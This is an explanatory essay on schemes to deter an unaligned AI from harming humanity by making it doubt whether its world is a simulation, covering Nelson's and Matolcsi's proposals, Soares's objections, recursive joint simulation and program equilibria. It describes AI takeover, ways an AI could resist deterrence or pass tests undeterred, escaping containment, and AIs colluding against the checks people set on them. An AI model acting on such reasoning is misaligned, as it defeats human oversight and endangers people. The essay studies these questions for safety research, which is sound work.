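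Alice's AI must also be "transparent", meaning that AIXI can predict what it will do. Nelson's version of AIXI has limited computing power, and it assumes that any situation it can't compute will bring zero reward for ever. If Alice's AI were too complicated to predict, AIXI would expect no reward in the world where she won, so it would act as if Bob had won. Nelson notes that this is a quirk of the design. If the rewards ran from −1 to 0, the same assumption would make AIXI seek out situations it couldn't compute.

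The example uses what Nelson calls "many unrealistic postulates". The one that helps Alice most is that her AI knows exactly which AI Bob would have built and what it would have observed. Real simulators would have to guess both, which leads to the main objection to later versions of the idea.

### What could make an AI immune

Nelson listed several ways an AI might be "deterrence-proof". It might destroy the world before it considered simulations, although it could conceivably change its mind later and recreate a world for people. Flawed reasoning might lead it to reject the simulation hypothesis. Its makers, sure that their own world was real, might program it to assume the same. An AI that evolved might acquire that assumption because it was useful. Nelson considered the AI irrational in all of these cases, in the limited sense that AIs in its position would on average achieve more of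 their goals if they took the possibility of simulation seriously.

An AI could also resist without making a mistake. It might create many simulated copies of itself, as Dr. Evil does in the brain race. It might have goals that refer explicitly to things outside any simulation, or a basic goal of never letting anyone manipulate it by reward or punishment. It might even modify itself in advance to ignore such threats.

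Nelson thought people would have to be "pretty lucky" for the strategy to work, but that it might be worth trying because so much was at stake. He conceded that he and his readers would dismiss the argument as idiotic if someone used it on them, and guessed that Elga would not really surrender in Dr. Evil's place. He was asking only whether an AI might accept reasoning that people would not.

To deal with an AI that never considers that it might be simulated, Nelson suggested testing both Alice's and Bob's AIs in simulated worlds before trusting either. Such an AI will misbehave in the test and give itself away, while one that takes the possibility seriously can be deterred. He recognised that an AI might be suspicious enough to pass the test but not enough to be deterred, and that an AI might also escape its containment.

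### Why the AI's goals matter

The rogue AI in Nelson's original message wanted to carry out a long but finite calculation. This makes it a convenient target for deterrence, because a correct answer is just as correct when a simulated AI computes it. The enforcer can therefore give the simulated AI what it wants or withhold it. The AI also needs only a finite amount of computing power to finish, so it may lose very little by leaving the Earth alone. AIXI is similar, since its reward signal is equally real to it inside a simulation.

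The threat fails against an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible in base reality, the standard example of an AI with a pointless and unlimited goal. Like the AI that cared only about real factories, it loses nothing it values when a simulator switches it off, so *L* is zero and no credence in being simulated would deter it.

The enforcer can still influence this AI by offering it something in base reality. David Matolcsi proposed this in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). He assumes that in some possible futures, humanity builds a superintelligence that shares its values and settles a large part of the universe. He wants those people to spend a small fraction of their resources on simulating societies that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations must fool a "young" AI, one just capable of taking over its world. If computer simulations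 aren't convincing enough, the simulators could use real planets with evolved life and a fake sky.

When an unaligned AI takes over one of these worlds, the simulators watch what it does next. To earn the reward, it must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI, otherwise leave people unharmed, and rewrite its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. Once it has done this, it may conquer the rest of its universe, and the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it harms people, or starts testing whether its world is simulated before it has rewritten its code, the best it can expect is a server to run on. The rule against early testing is meant to stop an AI from waiting until it is clever enough to see through the simulation. In base reality, the AI may later become confident that its world is real, but by then it can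 no longer harm anyone.

Suppose a paperclip maximiser has credence *q* that it is in such a simulation. By sparing the Earth, it gains ten planets if it is in one and loses one planet if it isn't. It should therefore spare the Earth if 10*q* is greater than 1 − *q*, or when *q* is above one in eleven. This is about ninety times the threshold for AIXI. The threshold is higher because the paperclip maximiser values each additional planet as much as the last, whereas Nelson's AI had almost everything it could want even after sparing people.

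Matolcsi would vary the reward with the AI's conduct. He would reduce the ten planets in proportion to the number of people killed in the takeover, and give only two for permanently sparing some population. He would demand more of an AI that wants only to survive or to finish a limited task. He would guarantee its success if it handed power to a successor aligned with humanity, keeping only some protection for itself. He would give it a 50 per cent chance of success if it merely spared people, and at most 25 per cent if it harmed them needlessly.

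Matolcsi says that none of this is a threat, because every AI he creates should end up better off for having existed. His claim is easiest to accept for the paperclip maximiser, which loses nothing by refusing his offer. An AI that cares about surviving and faces a 75 per cent chance of being switched off if it disobeys is in much the same position as Nelson's copy.

Matolcsi's concern for the AI also gives it a clue about whether it is in a simulation. He would refuse to simulate an AI that found its whole existence miserable, even if it wanted to go on living. Such an AI could therefore conclude that its world was real and that it was free to kill everyone. Matolcsi accepts this gap in the scheme rather than give up the principle, and he thinks such an AI is unlikely to arise.

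### What the scheme would cost

The number of simulations may matter less than the total reward. If an AI adds up the paperclips that its way of deciding would produce across all its copies, then one simulation with a reward of ten million planets should influence it as much as a million simulations with ten planets each. Several commenters on the post made similar points, and Matolcsi agreed. He still prefers many simulations, in case the AI cares more about how likely it is to be in one. Running more of them would add little, because he expects the rewards to take far more resources than the computing.

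The reward may have to be much larger than ten planets. The quickest way for an AI to colonise the universe might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory, and sparing people could delay its first spacecraft. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that a year's delay puts about three galaxies, or one five-billionth of the reachable universe, permanently out of reach. Rival alien civilisations could raise the loss to one part in a hundred million. Matolcsi would offer the AI several times what it expected to lose, and thinks enough people would contribute to cover a reward of about one part in ten million. Even this would do little to prevent killing during the takeover, because an AI competing to seize power first would risk losing the whole universe by holding back, which is far more than any deduction from its reward.

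One commenter objected that an AI could run simulations too. After conquering the universe, it could simulate young AIs like its former self in worlds where conquest went unpunished. If AIs usually defeat humans, the victorious AIs would have far more resources for this than the surviving humans, and a young AI that suspected it was in a simulation would have little reason to think that humans were running it. Matolcsi answers that the AI would have to outbid the humans as well as run more simulations. An AI that values all planets equally would not give up ten planets to gain one, but people who want to save the Earth might. This answer works as long as the humans are offering a reward. If they only threaten to switch the AI off, it has no offer to outbid, and the side that runs more simulations wins, as in the brain race.

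### Whether the simulators could find the right AI

The most serious objection in the same discussion came from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had earlier argued that decision theory would not save humanity from a hostile AI. Surviving humans don't know which AI destroyed the less fortunate civilisations. It may have wanted paperclips, giant gold obelisks or something nobody has thought of, and countless details of its history may have been different. If there are about 2^*N* equally likely possibilities, a simulator who picks one at random has a 1 in 2^*N* chance of simulating any particular AI. Soares concludes that an AI should reduce its credence in being simulated by a factor of 2^*N*. With *N* = 75, there are about 38 thousand billion billion possibilities, so a billion simulations would have only about a one in 38 trillion chance of including a particular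 AI.

Matolcsi replies that the AI had no more reason to expect its particular history in base reality than in a simulation, so the factor of 2^*N* applies to both and cancels out. In his example, evolved life succeeds in aligning AI in half of all worlds, and each successful civilisation simulates two worlds in which alignment failed. There are then two simulated takeovers for every real one, so an AI that knows only this should be two-thirds confident that it is simulated. If it then learns the strength of gravity on its planet and the name of the person who created it, its credence should stay at two-thirds, provided these details are as unlikely in a simulation as in reality.

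Soares doubts that a simulator could easily produce the right range of civilisations. He compares the problem to a gas that started out compressed in the corner of a chamber and has since spread through it. It is easy to invent a plausible arrangement of the particles today, but hardly any of these arrangements would lead back to the corner if the laws of physics ran in reverse. Similarly, a simulator could invent a believable civilisation that could never have developed from the Big Bang. To avoid this, it might have to simulate the universe from the beginning.

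The dispute therefore depends on how much vaguer the simulators' guesses are than reality, and whether the AI can exploit the difference. Suppose that only one in 2^*k* of the simulated AIs is of a kind that could have arisen naturally, and that an AI can tell that it is of this kind. In Matolcsi's example, the odds that it is simulated fall from 2:1 to 2:2^*k*. If *k* is 10, the probability is about 0.2 per cent. Nelson's AIXI would still comply, but the paperclip maximiser would demand more than 512 planets instead of ten. If *k* is 75, it would demand more planets than anyone could give.

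Matolcsi sees no reason why a young AI would know the range of possible worlds better than a civilisation with superintelligent help. If it doesn't, *k* is effectively zero for that AI and his scheme still works. Soares answers that the AI only has to prefer simple explanations, not work out the whole range, and that "I am real" is simpler than "I am one particular simulation out of the many that someone could have run". Matolcsi thinks it takes about as much information to pick out a computer on a distant planet as to pick out the Earth. Neither persuaded the other. Matolcsi's argument seems stronger for an AI that estimates how many others share its situation, and Soares's for one that, like AIXI, judges a hypothesis by the length of its description.

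Soares also questions whether there would be enough survivors to offer the AI enough in return. Someone who gives humanity a 20 per cent chance of aligning AI need not think that 20 per cent of possible futures go well, because the outcome may already be settled in a way that nobody can see yet. Soares uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which chance events split the world into branches. If humanity is 75 lucky coin tosses away from success, the surviving branches are so few that everything they own would hardly be enough to trade for one star for the other branches.

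Matolcsi replies that the rescue could come from any successful civilisation resembling this one, even if its history diverged from ours 200 years ago. Soares agrees that 75 coin tosses fifty years ago could have made a great difference by changing who was born. But civilisations that diverged earlier have more failed counterparts to rescue, and so fewer resources for each.

### Later versions

Turchin addresses his paper to the AI itself, on the assumption that any AI interested in improving itself will read what people have written about AI. He tries to avoid relying on Nelson's friendly AI. He argues that the AI might be inside several layers of simulation, and that whoever runs them might want to know how it treats its creators. The tester could even be another AI checking how its own future versions behave. He asks the AI not only to let humans survive but to behave as a benevolent AI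 would, using about a millionth of its resources. For an AI that controlled a galaxy, that would be the energy of roughly 100,000 stars.

This avoids relying on Nelson's personal promise, but it makes the simulators' wishes harder to guess. Turchin puts the chance that an AI is simulated above 0.5, and perhaps above 0.99, if it accepts Bostrom's reasoning. But the deterrent depends on the chance that the AI is in a simulation that tests kindness to humans, which could be far smaller. Matolcsi says his own scheme has the same weakness, because an AI might think of so many possible simulators that it ignores them all.

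Turchin has a better answer to the objection that far-fetched possibilities can cancel out, since for every simulator that rewards sparing people, an AI can imagine one that rewards killing them. Turchin points out that killing people is irreversible, whereas an AI that spares them can still kill them later. This gives a cautious AI a reason to delay killing people even if it has never heard of simulations, but it doesn't give the AI a reason to spare them permanently.

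*The Simulation Gambit*, a post that the online forum LessWrong automatically rejected, considers several AIs at once. It argues that an AI planning a rebellion could never trust its allies, since any of them might be a "honeypot" planted by the simulators to test it. Cooperation earns 10 if the other AI cooperates, −5 if it defects and 10 if it is a honeypot. Defection earns 15, 0 and minus infinity in the same three cases. Because the penalty is infinite, any chance of a honeypot is enough to deter every AI. But any chance of a simulator that gave the same penalty for cooperation would be just as decisive, and an AI that considered both possibilities would have no way to choose.

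If the penalty is finite, the size needed to deter defection depends on the chance that the other AI is a honeypot. Defection gains 5 whenever the other AI is genuine. If the chance of a honeypot is 1 per cent, the penalty for defecting against one must exceed 485 to make cooperation the better choice, and if the chance is 0.1 per cent, it must exceed 4,985. *The Simulation Gambit* adds that some AI is almost certain to be a honeypot once there are enough AIs. This would be true if each AI had an independent chance of being one. But if the honeypots are there because the whole world is simulated, a real world contains none, and the chance of meeting one can't exceed the chance that the world is a simulation. The post also concedes that an AI might slowly stop doubting that its world is real if it kept looking for signs of a simulation and found none.

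### From one AI to many

Nelson and Matolcsi both consider one AI that has already won and some humans who need very little. In a civilisation of AIs that must leave one another alone, an AI may have to give up far more to behave well. Suppose that 100 AIs hold equal shares of all energy and computing power, and one of them finds a way to take everything. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, keeping the peace is worth 0.01 to it and conquest is worth 1. A simulator's threat to switch it off will deter it only if *q* is above 0.99, compared with 0.001 in the coin puzzle. Promising it a reward is no easier. Matolcsi accepts Soares's point that nobody can persuade an AI to give up half the universe by offering it less than half in return, and this AI would be giving up 99 per cent.

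But an AI with modest goals will comply at the same low credence as AIXI if its own share already gives it 0.999 of what it could ever want. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that many AIs may be like this. Redwood uses "fitness-seeking" for AIs that mainly want to do well in training and evaluation, for example by getting a high reward on the task at hand. Each running copy of a model may care only about its own reward, so two copies need not share a goal. People could often satisfy such AIs with few resources.

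Different beliefs would make deterrence less reliable even among AIs with the same goals. After hearing Nelson's promise, an AI that counts copies might set *q* close to 1, while a neighbour that weighs the lengths of programs might set it below 0.001. Some AIs could also be immune for one of the reasons on Nelson's list. If each of the 100 had an independent 1 per cent chance of immunity, the chance that at least one was immune would be 63 per cent. AIs built to the same design would be more likely to be all immune or all deterrable. One immune AI need not cause a disaster if the other 99 can restrain it, but peace would then depend on them as well as on the simulator.

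Outsiders could also use the same method for other purposes. Redwood Research warns that AIs that are easy to satisfy are also easy for other AIs or people seeking power to manipulate, and that some might respond to "remote incentives" from parties with no access to the project that runs them. An AI that leaves its neighbours alone for fear that a simulator might switch it off could also decide to attack them if it thought another simulator might reward it.

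## How agents that simulate each other can sustain cooperation

Nelson and Matolcsi both rely on an outsider who runs the simulation and decides how to treat the AI inside it. AIs that coexist could instead simulate one another and use the results to decide whom to trust. Kovarik and colleagues analyse one version, recursive joint simulation, in which the AIs watch a simulation of their own meeting before they act. An AI that behaves badly in the simulation loses the other AI's cooperation in base reality.

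In a version of the raiding game with a slightly smaller prize, two AIs meet once, and each can respect or raid the other's share. If neither raids, each gets 3. If both raid, each gets 1. If only one raids, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each does better by raiding, whatever the other does.

### Why a single simulation fails

Suppose the AIs have a device that copies their code, simulates their meeting and shows them the result. Each AI could adopt the rule "I will respect your share if your simulated copy respected mine." If both followed this rule, an AI whose copy raided in the simulation would get 0 instead of 3, because its real neighbour would raid it while it held back.

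The rule fails because each AI can tell whether it is real or simulated, since only the real AIs have watched a simulation. A real AI knows that nothing it does now can affect its neighbour's choice, so it raids, and so does the neighbour. The simulated AIs can predict this, so they have no reason to behave well either. Kovarik and colleagues compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma played twice in which only the second round counts. Mutual raiding is still the only equilibrium outcome.

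### Simulations within simulations

The remedy is to give the simulated AIs a device of their own. They also watch a simulation before acting, the AIs in that simulation watch another, and so on. To stop the chain from going on for ever, each device has a small chance, such as 1 per cent, of failing to run. If a device fails, the AIs using it must act immediately.

A short program can do all of this. Let *p* be the probability that a device runs.

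1. With probability 1 − *p*, start with an empty record. Otherwise, run this whole program again and keep the record it produces.
2. Show the record to both AIs and ask each for its action.
3. Add the two actions to the end of the record.

The first pair of actions in the finished record comes from the deepest simulation, and the last pair comes from the real AIs. Only the last pair determines the payoffs.

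An AI can see how many simulations are below it, but not how many are above. If its record shows 12 earlier meetings, it may be real, or it may be in a simulation that other AIs are watching. The probability that it is *n* levels below base reality is *p*ⁿ(1 − *p*), so the probability that it is real (*n* = 0) is 1 − *p*. If *p* is 0.99, the AI should be 99 per cent sure that it is simulated.

Now suppose both AIs follow a rule of permanent retaliation, which game theorists call "grim trigger". Each respects its neighbour's share as long as the record contains no raids, and raids if it contains even one. An AI with a clean record has two options. If it shows restraint, every later pair will do the same, and the real AI will get 3. If it raids, it gets 4 if it is real. But if it is simulated, every later pair will see the raid and retaliate, and the real AI will get only 1. Restraint is at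 least as good as raiding when

3 ≥ 4(1 − *p*) + 1*p*, or *p* ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3.

When *p* is 0.99, raiding brings an average of 1.03.

The AIs also have a reason to retaliate. An AI that sees a raid in the record expects its neighbour to raid, so if the AI is real rather than simulated, it gets 1 by raiding and 0 by holding back.

This is the compliance condition from the Dr. Evil case, with *q* equal to *p*, a gain *G* of 1 and a loss *L* of 2. The chain contains *p*/(1 − *p*) simulations on average, so the condition is met when this average is at least *G*/*L*. In this game, the average must be at least 0.5. With the original prize of 5 for a successful raid, it would have to be at least 1.

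### What the simulated agents stand to lose

The simulated AIs care only about base reality. Kovarik and colleagues chose this case because the torture in Elga's story has no effect on an agent that doesn't mind what happens to it in a simulation. The paperclip maximiser was immune to Nelson's threat for the same reason. It can be deterred in a recursive joint simulation, because a simulated raid leads its real neighbour to raid its real factories. This deterrent doesn't require anyone to hurt the simulated AI or keep it running afterwards.

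However, the simulated AI must care about what its real counterpart gets. An AI that wants paperclips in base reality will care automatically. The fitness-seeking AIs that Redwood Research describes might not, since each copy may care only about its own reward.

The AIs also have a firmer basis for doubt than Dr. Evil, because they know that the device exists and they know *p*. In Weatherson's terms, they face risk rather than uncertainty. The dispute over the indifference principle matters less too, because each time the program runs, at most one pair of AIs acts after seeing exactly 12 meetings. An AI in that position only has to estimate how much longer the chain is, which depends on *p*, and not which of several individuals with the same record it is. Kovarik and colleagues show that the standard rules for self-locating belief all give the same answer here, except for one that favours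 possibilities in which the agent acts fewer times.

The AI also does not need to accept any controversial view about Newcomb's problem. Its simulated raid causes the retaliation in the ordinary way, because the neighbour sees the raid on a screen.

### The equivalence with repeated games

Neighbours who meet every day can deter a raid by threatening to punish it later. AIs that meet only once can't do this, but they can first watch a simulation of their meeting, in which their simulated copies also watch a simulation first, and so on. Each AI can then punish the other for what its copy did. Kovarik and colleagues prove that this recursive joint simulation gives the players the same incentives as meeting repeatedly.

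Two games are strategically equivalent if every combination of strategies gives the players the same expected payoffs in both. Their theorem states that, for any game and any *p* of at least 0 but less than 1, playing the game once with recursive joint simulation is strategically equivalent to repeating it infinitely many times with a discount factor of *p*. A discount factor of *p* means that each round counts *p* times as much as the one before.

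The proof compares the weight of each round in two games, with rounds numbered from zero. In the infinitely repeated game, round *t* has a weight of *p*ᵗ(1 − *p*), where the factor of 1 − *p* makes the weights add up to one. In the other game, play continues after each round with probability *p*, and only the last round counts. The players reach round *t* with probability *p*ᵗ and then stop with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that round *t* is the one that counts is also *p*ᵗ(1 − *p*). Any set of strategies therefore has the same expected payoffs in both games.

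This second game is the same as recursive joint simulation. The deepest simulation is round zero and the real meeting is the last round. In both games, the players see everything that happened in earlier rounds but don't know whether there will be another. The program sets the chain's length before anyone acts, but this makes no difference because the AIs can't see it.

Results about repeated games therefore apply here too, including the folk theorem. A set of payoffs is feasible if some mixture of the game's outcomes gives the players those payoffs on average. A player's minmax value is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. By the folk theorem, if a set of payoffs is feasible and gives every player more than its minmax value, there is some *p*₀ below 1 such that, for every *p* from *p*₀ up to 1, some Nash equilibrium has exactly those payoffs.

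In the raiding game, each AI's minmax value is 1, because it can always get at least that much by raiding. The theorem therefore allows an equilibrium in which both get 3, but it also allows very unfair ones, and mutual raiding remains an equilibrium.

The minmax value also shows which AIs the scheme can't restrain. If an AI can take everything its neighbours own whatever they do, its minmax value is everything, and no amount of simulation will give it a reason to hold back. Simulation can deter it if its neighbours can stop it once they have been warned. Suppose one of 100 equal AIs could seize all the others' shares by surprise, but would end up with nothing if they had seen it try in a simulation. Peace is worth 0.01 to it, a successful conquest 1 and a failed one 0, so it needs a *p* of at least (1 − 0.01)/(1 − 0), or 0.99. A hidden simulator that threatened to switch the AI off would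 have to make it equally sure that it was simulated, which would be very difficult. AIs that share a device could set *p* to 0.99 and run an average of 99 simulations, since the equivalence holds for any number of players.

A fixed limit on the number of simulations is a bigger problem, because it removes the incentive to cooperate. Suppose each device runs with probability 0.8, but the chain can never contain more than three simulations. This is equivalent to a four-round game with weights of 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and 0.512. An AI that sees three simulations knows that it is real and will raid. An AI that sees two can predict this, so it will raid as well, and the same reasoning applies to AIs that see one or none. Some other games allow cooperation over a known number of rounds, but the prisoner's dilemma doesn't. The chance of running another simulation can vary from level to level without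 causing this problem. For example, a human operator might have to pull a lever for each simulation, and might lose patience at any point.

### Programs that read or run one another

AIs may not need a shared device if they can read each other's code. In a program game, each player submits a program to act for it, and every program receives the others' source code before choosing an action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, so no player can gain by submitting a different program.

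The simplest example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If one player submits CliqueBot in the raiding game, the other gets 3 by submitting the same program and at most 1 by submitting anything else. In 2004, Tennenholtz used programs of this kind to prove a folk theorem for program games. But *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that two versions of CliqueBot will defect against each other even if they differ only by an extra space in the code.

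In *49*, a podcast interview (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld recalled an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words as a rough sign that it would cooperate. He thought the winner had contained those words and defected anyway.

A program can avoid relying on appearances by trying to prove what its opponent will do. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit it if its proof system never proves anything false. It is less obvious what two DupocBots will do when they meet, since each seems to need the other to decide first.

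Two DupocBots cooperate with each other because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Under this theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. If the statement "both DupocBots cooperate" were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The proof system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate. Each program then finds that proof and cooperates. Critch showed in 2019 that this still works when programs search only for proofs up to some length, provided that the limit is high enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) puts this theory of length-limited programs into a form that a computer can check.

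Proofs are much harder to find when the opponent is a large neural network, so *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that simulates its opponent instead. This program, the "ε-grounded" FairBot, cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against FairBot and copies the opponent's action. When two FairBots meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates without starting another, and every program above it copies that action. Without the chance of immediate cooperation, the two programs would simulate each other forever.

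Suppose an AI submits a program that always raids against FairBot in the game above. FairBot shows restraint with probability ε and raids otherwise, so the raider averages 4ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 3ε. This is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating if ε is below two-thirds. The condition is the same as for permanent retaliation, because FairBot runs its opponent with probability 1 − ε, which must be at least one-third. A smaller ε makes FairBot harder to exploit but slower, since two FairBots take about 1/ε steps to reach an answer.

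AIs need not all choose the same program to cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that FairBot and proof-based programs cooperate with each other. One such proof-based program cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will too". It can easily prove this about FairBot, which either cooperates straight away or copies the other program's action.

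FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, although it could exploit them without being punished. Filan found this "pretty sad". Oesterheld replied that it might not be a mistake, because a cautious opponent could choose its program at random from a list. The first program always cooperates, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperated with the first, the third only with programs that cooperated with the second, and so on. A program that meets the first may therefore be in a simulation that the second is running to check whether it cooperates. An AI might spare a helpless neighbour for the same reason, but only if it thought that someone able to retaliate was likely to be watching.

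### More than two agents

A civilisation has many members, but the original FairBot doesn't extend easily beyond two players. Cooper and colleagues consider what happens if it simulates both of its opponents in a three-player game. Each simulation starts almost two more on average, so the number tends to keep growing even though each one has a chance ε of stopping. If ε is 0.01, the probability that the process ever ends is about 1 per cent.

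FairBot could simulate one opponent at random, which is enough in some games but fails when the punishment has to target a particular player. Suppose the first of three AIs can punish either of the others by taking resources from it and giving them to the remaining AI. The first AI simulates the second and sees it defect. It can't tell whether the second defected first or was punishing the third for an earlier defection, so it can't tell which of them to punish.

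To solve this, Cooper and colleagues designed a program that first randomly selects how far down the chain it is. It then runs all the other programs with altered random numbers, so that they act as if they were at deeper levels. If every program has access to the same sequence of random numbers, they stop together and each can inspect the whole history. The full folk theorem then holds for any number of players, and the programs in effect run a recursive joint simulation without a central device. They must save the results of earlier simulations, because repeating them all could make the expected running time infinite.

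Without shared random numbers, the theorem fails for every program that uses its opponents' code only by running it, as long as the programs can't deliberately run forever. Cooper and colleagues show this with three numbered pirates who have stolen 30 gold pieces. If they all cooperate, each gets 10. If some defect, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing. If at least two pirates hire a lawyer, the lawyer enforces an equal split and each pirate gets 9.

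The lawyer is an effective punishment only if two pirates hire one at the same time. Without shared random numbers, the new program that Cooper and colleagues designed would let the first pirate gain by defecting with probability three-quarters, using a random number that stays the same throughout its opponents' simulations. Each of the other two would detect this at most three-quarters of the time, independently of the other, so both would hire a lawyer only nine times in sixteen. The first pirate would then get 10.75 on average, compared with 10 for cooperating. If the others punished it by defecting instead, it would still get about 10.66.

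The problem disappears in games where each player's action changes everyone's payoff by a fixed amount, whatever the others do, because a punishment by one AI then works even if the others miss the offence. Where punishment needs several AIs to act together, a civilisation would have to maintain a public source of random numbers that all of them could trust.

### When only one side can simulate

Simulation may also be expensive, or available to only one side. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who is thinking of letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 savings. If the AI is honest, she and Bobble each make $25,000. If it isn't, Bobble takes the savings and the profit, $150,000 in all. If Alice can't simulate the AI, she expects Bobble to cheat and keeps her money in the bank.

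Bobble now shares enough of the AI's code for Alice to simulate it for $7,000, and the AI can't tell whether she has done so. The best outcome would be for Bobble to be honest and Alice to trust it without checking, but then Bobble would be tempted to cheat. In the equilibrium where they do business, Bobble cheats 7 per cent of the time and Alice checks five times out of six. Never checking would save Alice the $7,000 fee but lose her the same amount on average (7 per cent of $100,000). Bobble makes $25,000 if it is honest and the same on average if it cheats (a sixth of $150,000). Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble $25,000 compared with not doing business at all.

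If simulation becomes cheaper, Bobble cheats less. If a simulation cost $1,000, it would cheat only 1 per cent of the time. Alice still checks just as often, because her rate of checking depends on Bobble's temptation to cheat, which hasn't changed. Cheap enough simulation makes similar improvements possible in every game where the only obstacle to cooperation is lack of trust in the simulated player.

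In other games, simulation can do harm. Suppose two partners could each make 100 from a joint project, after which the second locks its share behind a password. If the first partner can simulate the second, it can learn the password and steal the money. The second partner foresees this and refuses to start the project, so neither makes the 100. In games where one side's gain is always the other's loss, simulation can help only the side that uses it.

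Alice's simulation also has to predict exactly what the AI will do. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) examines the case where the AI has a private source of randomness, so Alice can learn only how likely it is to cheat. In this version, an honest deal earns Alice and the AI's owner, Bob, $20,000 each, and a dishonest one transfers $100,000 from Alice to Bob. Simulation costs $2,000.

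Bob could send a robot that is always honest, but one that is honest 99 per cent of the time would earn him more, and Alice would still trust it. By the same reasoning, he would keep lowering the robot's honesty to about 83.5 per cent. At that level, Alice expects to make only $200 from the deal, so it isn't worth paying $2,000 to simulate the robot. Once she stops simulating, Bob has no reason to be honest at all, so she walks away.

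Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can choose to trust the robot partially, for smaller gains and losses. Bob then has to keep his robot honest about 88 per cent of the time, because below that Alice would switch to partial trust and he would earn less. This leaves Alice enough profit to cover the cost of simulating. Private randomness can even help where privacy matters, because a partner that could learn only that the password was random couldn't steal anything.

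Recursive joint simulation is less vulnerable to this trick because the AIs see what their neighbours did in many meetings rather than just one. If an AI raids at random 1 per cent of the time and *p* is 0.99, its neighbour will have seen a simulated raid before the real meeting about half the time. If the neighbour retaliates permanently, the AI therefore loses more than it gains by raiding occasionally.

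### What a civilisation would need

All of these schemes require AIs to reveal something about how they work, though not everything. An AI can show how it would treat a neighbour without giving away its passwords, but it must also show that the code it shares is the code it will use. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer warn that it might supply a fake, or change its code afterwards. A trusted third party could hold the programs and carry out their decisions. Alternatively, the AIs might use cryptography to run the simulation jointly, so that none of them learned anything if one failed to do its part.

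Language models can already analyse and adapt to each other's code to some extent. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), the best models scored above 85 per cent on a test of strategic reasoning about programs. Models playing open-source games also wrote programs that analysed their opponent's code and adapted to it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' strategies, without needing formal proofs.

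Agents may be able to sustain cooperation with only partial knowledge of each other. Duclaux and colleagues modelled programs that receive only a belief about which program they are facing, such as an AI might form by questioning another or knowing which company made it. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium, and more cooperation also emerged when successful programs displaced others. The researchers consider this a danger because AIs that people have set to check one another could use the same knowledge to collude.

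The simulations must also be indistinguishable from reality, which is much harder to arrange for an AI with telescopes and factories than for a program that reads a list of numbers. Like the AIs that watched a single simulation, an AI that knew it was real would have no reason to cooperate.

Finally, the AIs have to agree to take part. Kovarik and colleagues expect them to agree only if each prefers the result to what would happen otherwise, which should also rule out many of the bad equilibria that the folk theorem allows. But an AI that expects to win a war has no reason to agree. Its neighbours could treat a refusal like a raid and stop cooperating with it, but this would persuade it only if it needed their cooperation or feared their retaliation.

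## Whether threats would be carried out and heeded

AIs that watch a simulation of their own meeting have a practical reason to retaliate, because an AI that expects its neighbour to raid does better by raiding too. Most enforcers have no such reason, because punishing a target that has already defied the threat leaves the enforcer worse off without undoing the harm. A target that sees this may conclude that the enforcer won't carry out the threat.

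### The chain-store game

The economist Reinhard Selten devised the standard example in *The chain store paradox* (1978). A retail chain has a shop in each of 20 towns, and in each town a local rival may open a competing shop. The rivals decide one after another, and everyone sees what happened in the earlier towns. If a rival stays out, the chain earns 5 in that town and the rival earns 1 by doing something else. If the rival enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which gives each of them 0.

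The chain wants to deter rivals by threatening price wars, but in the last town there are no later rivals to deter. If the twentieth rival enters, the chain gets 2 by sharing the market and 0 by fighting, so it shares, and the rival, knowing this, enters. A price war in town 19 therefore can't keep anyone out of town 20, so the chain will share in town 19 as well. The same reasoning works back to the first town. Every rival enters, and the chain earns 40 in total instead of the 100 it would earn if they all stayed out.

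"Always fight" and "never enter" form a Nash equilibrium, since nobody gains by changing only their own plan. But this equilibrium depends on the threat of a price war that the chain would not start if a rival entered. Game theorists exclude such cases by requiring "subgame perfection": each player's plan must still be its best choice at every point the game could reach.

Real companies may not behave like this. A chain that fought the first three rivals and so kept out the other 17 would earn 85, and many rivals would presumably stay out after seeing those fights. In an earlier version of the paper, Selten (1974) called this conflict between plausible behaviour and game-theoretic reasoning "disturbing".

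A simulator that tests one AI once is like the chain in the last town. How tempted it is to let the offence go depends on the penalty. Torturing a copy takes computing power, but switching it off saves some. In Nelson's scheme, the simulator would therefore use more computing power to keep its promise to an obedient copy than to carry out its threat. This gives a rogue AI more reason to doubt that it would be spared for behaving well than that it would be switched off for destroying humanity. If it expects to be switched off either way, it has no reason to obey.

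### Commitment and reputation

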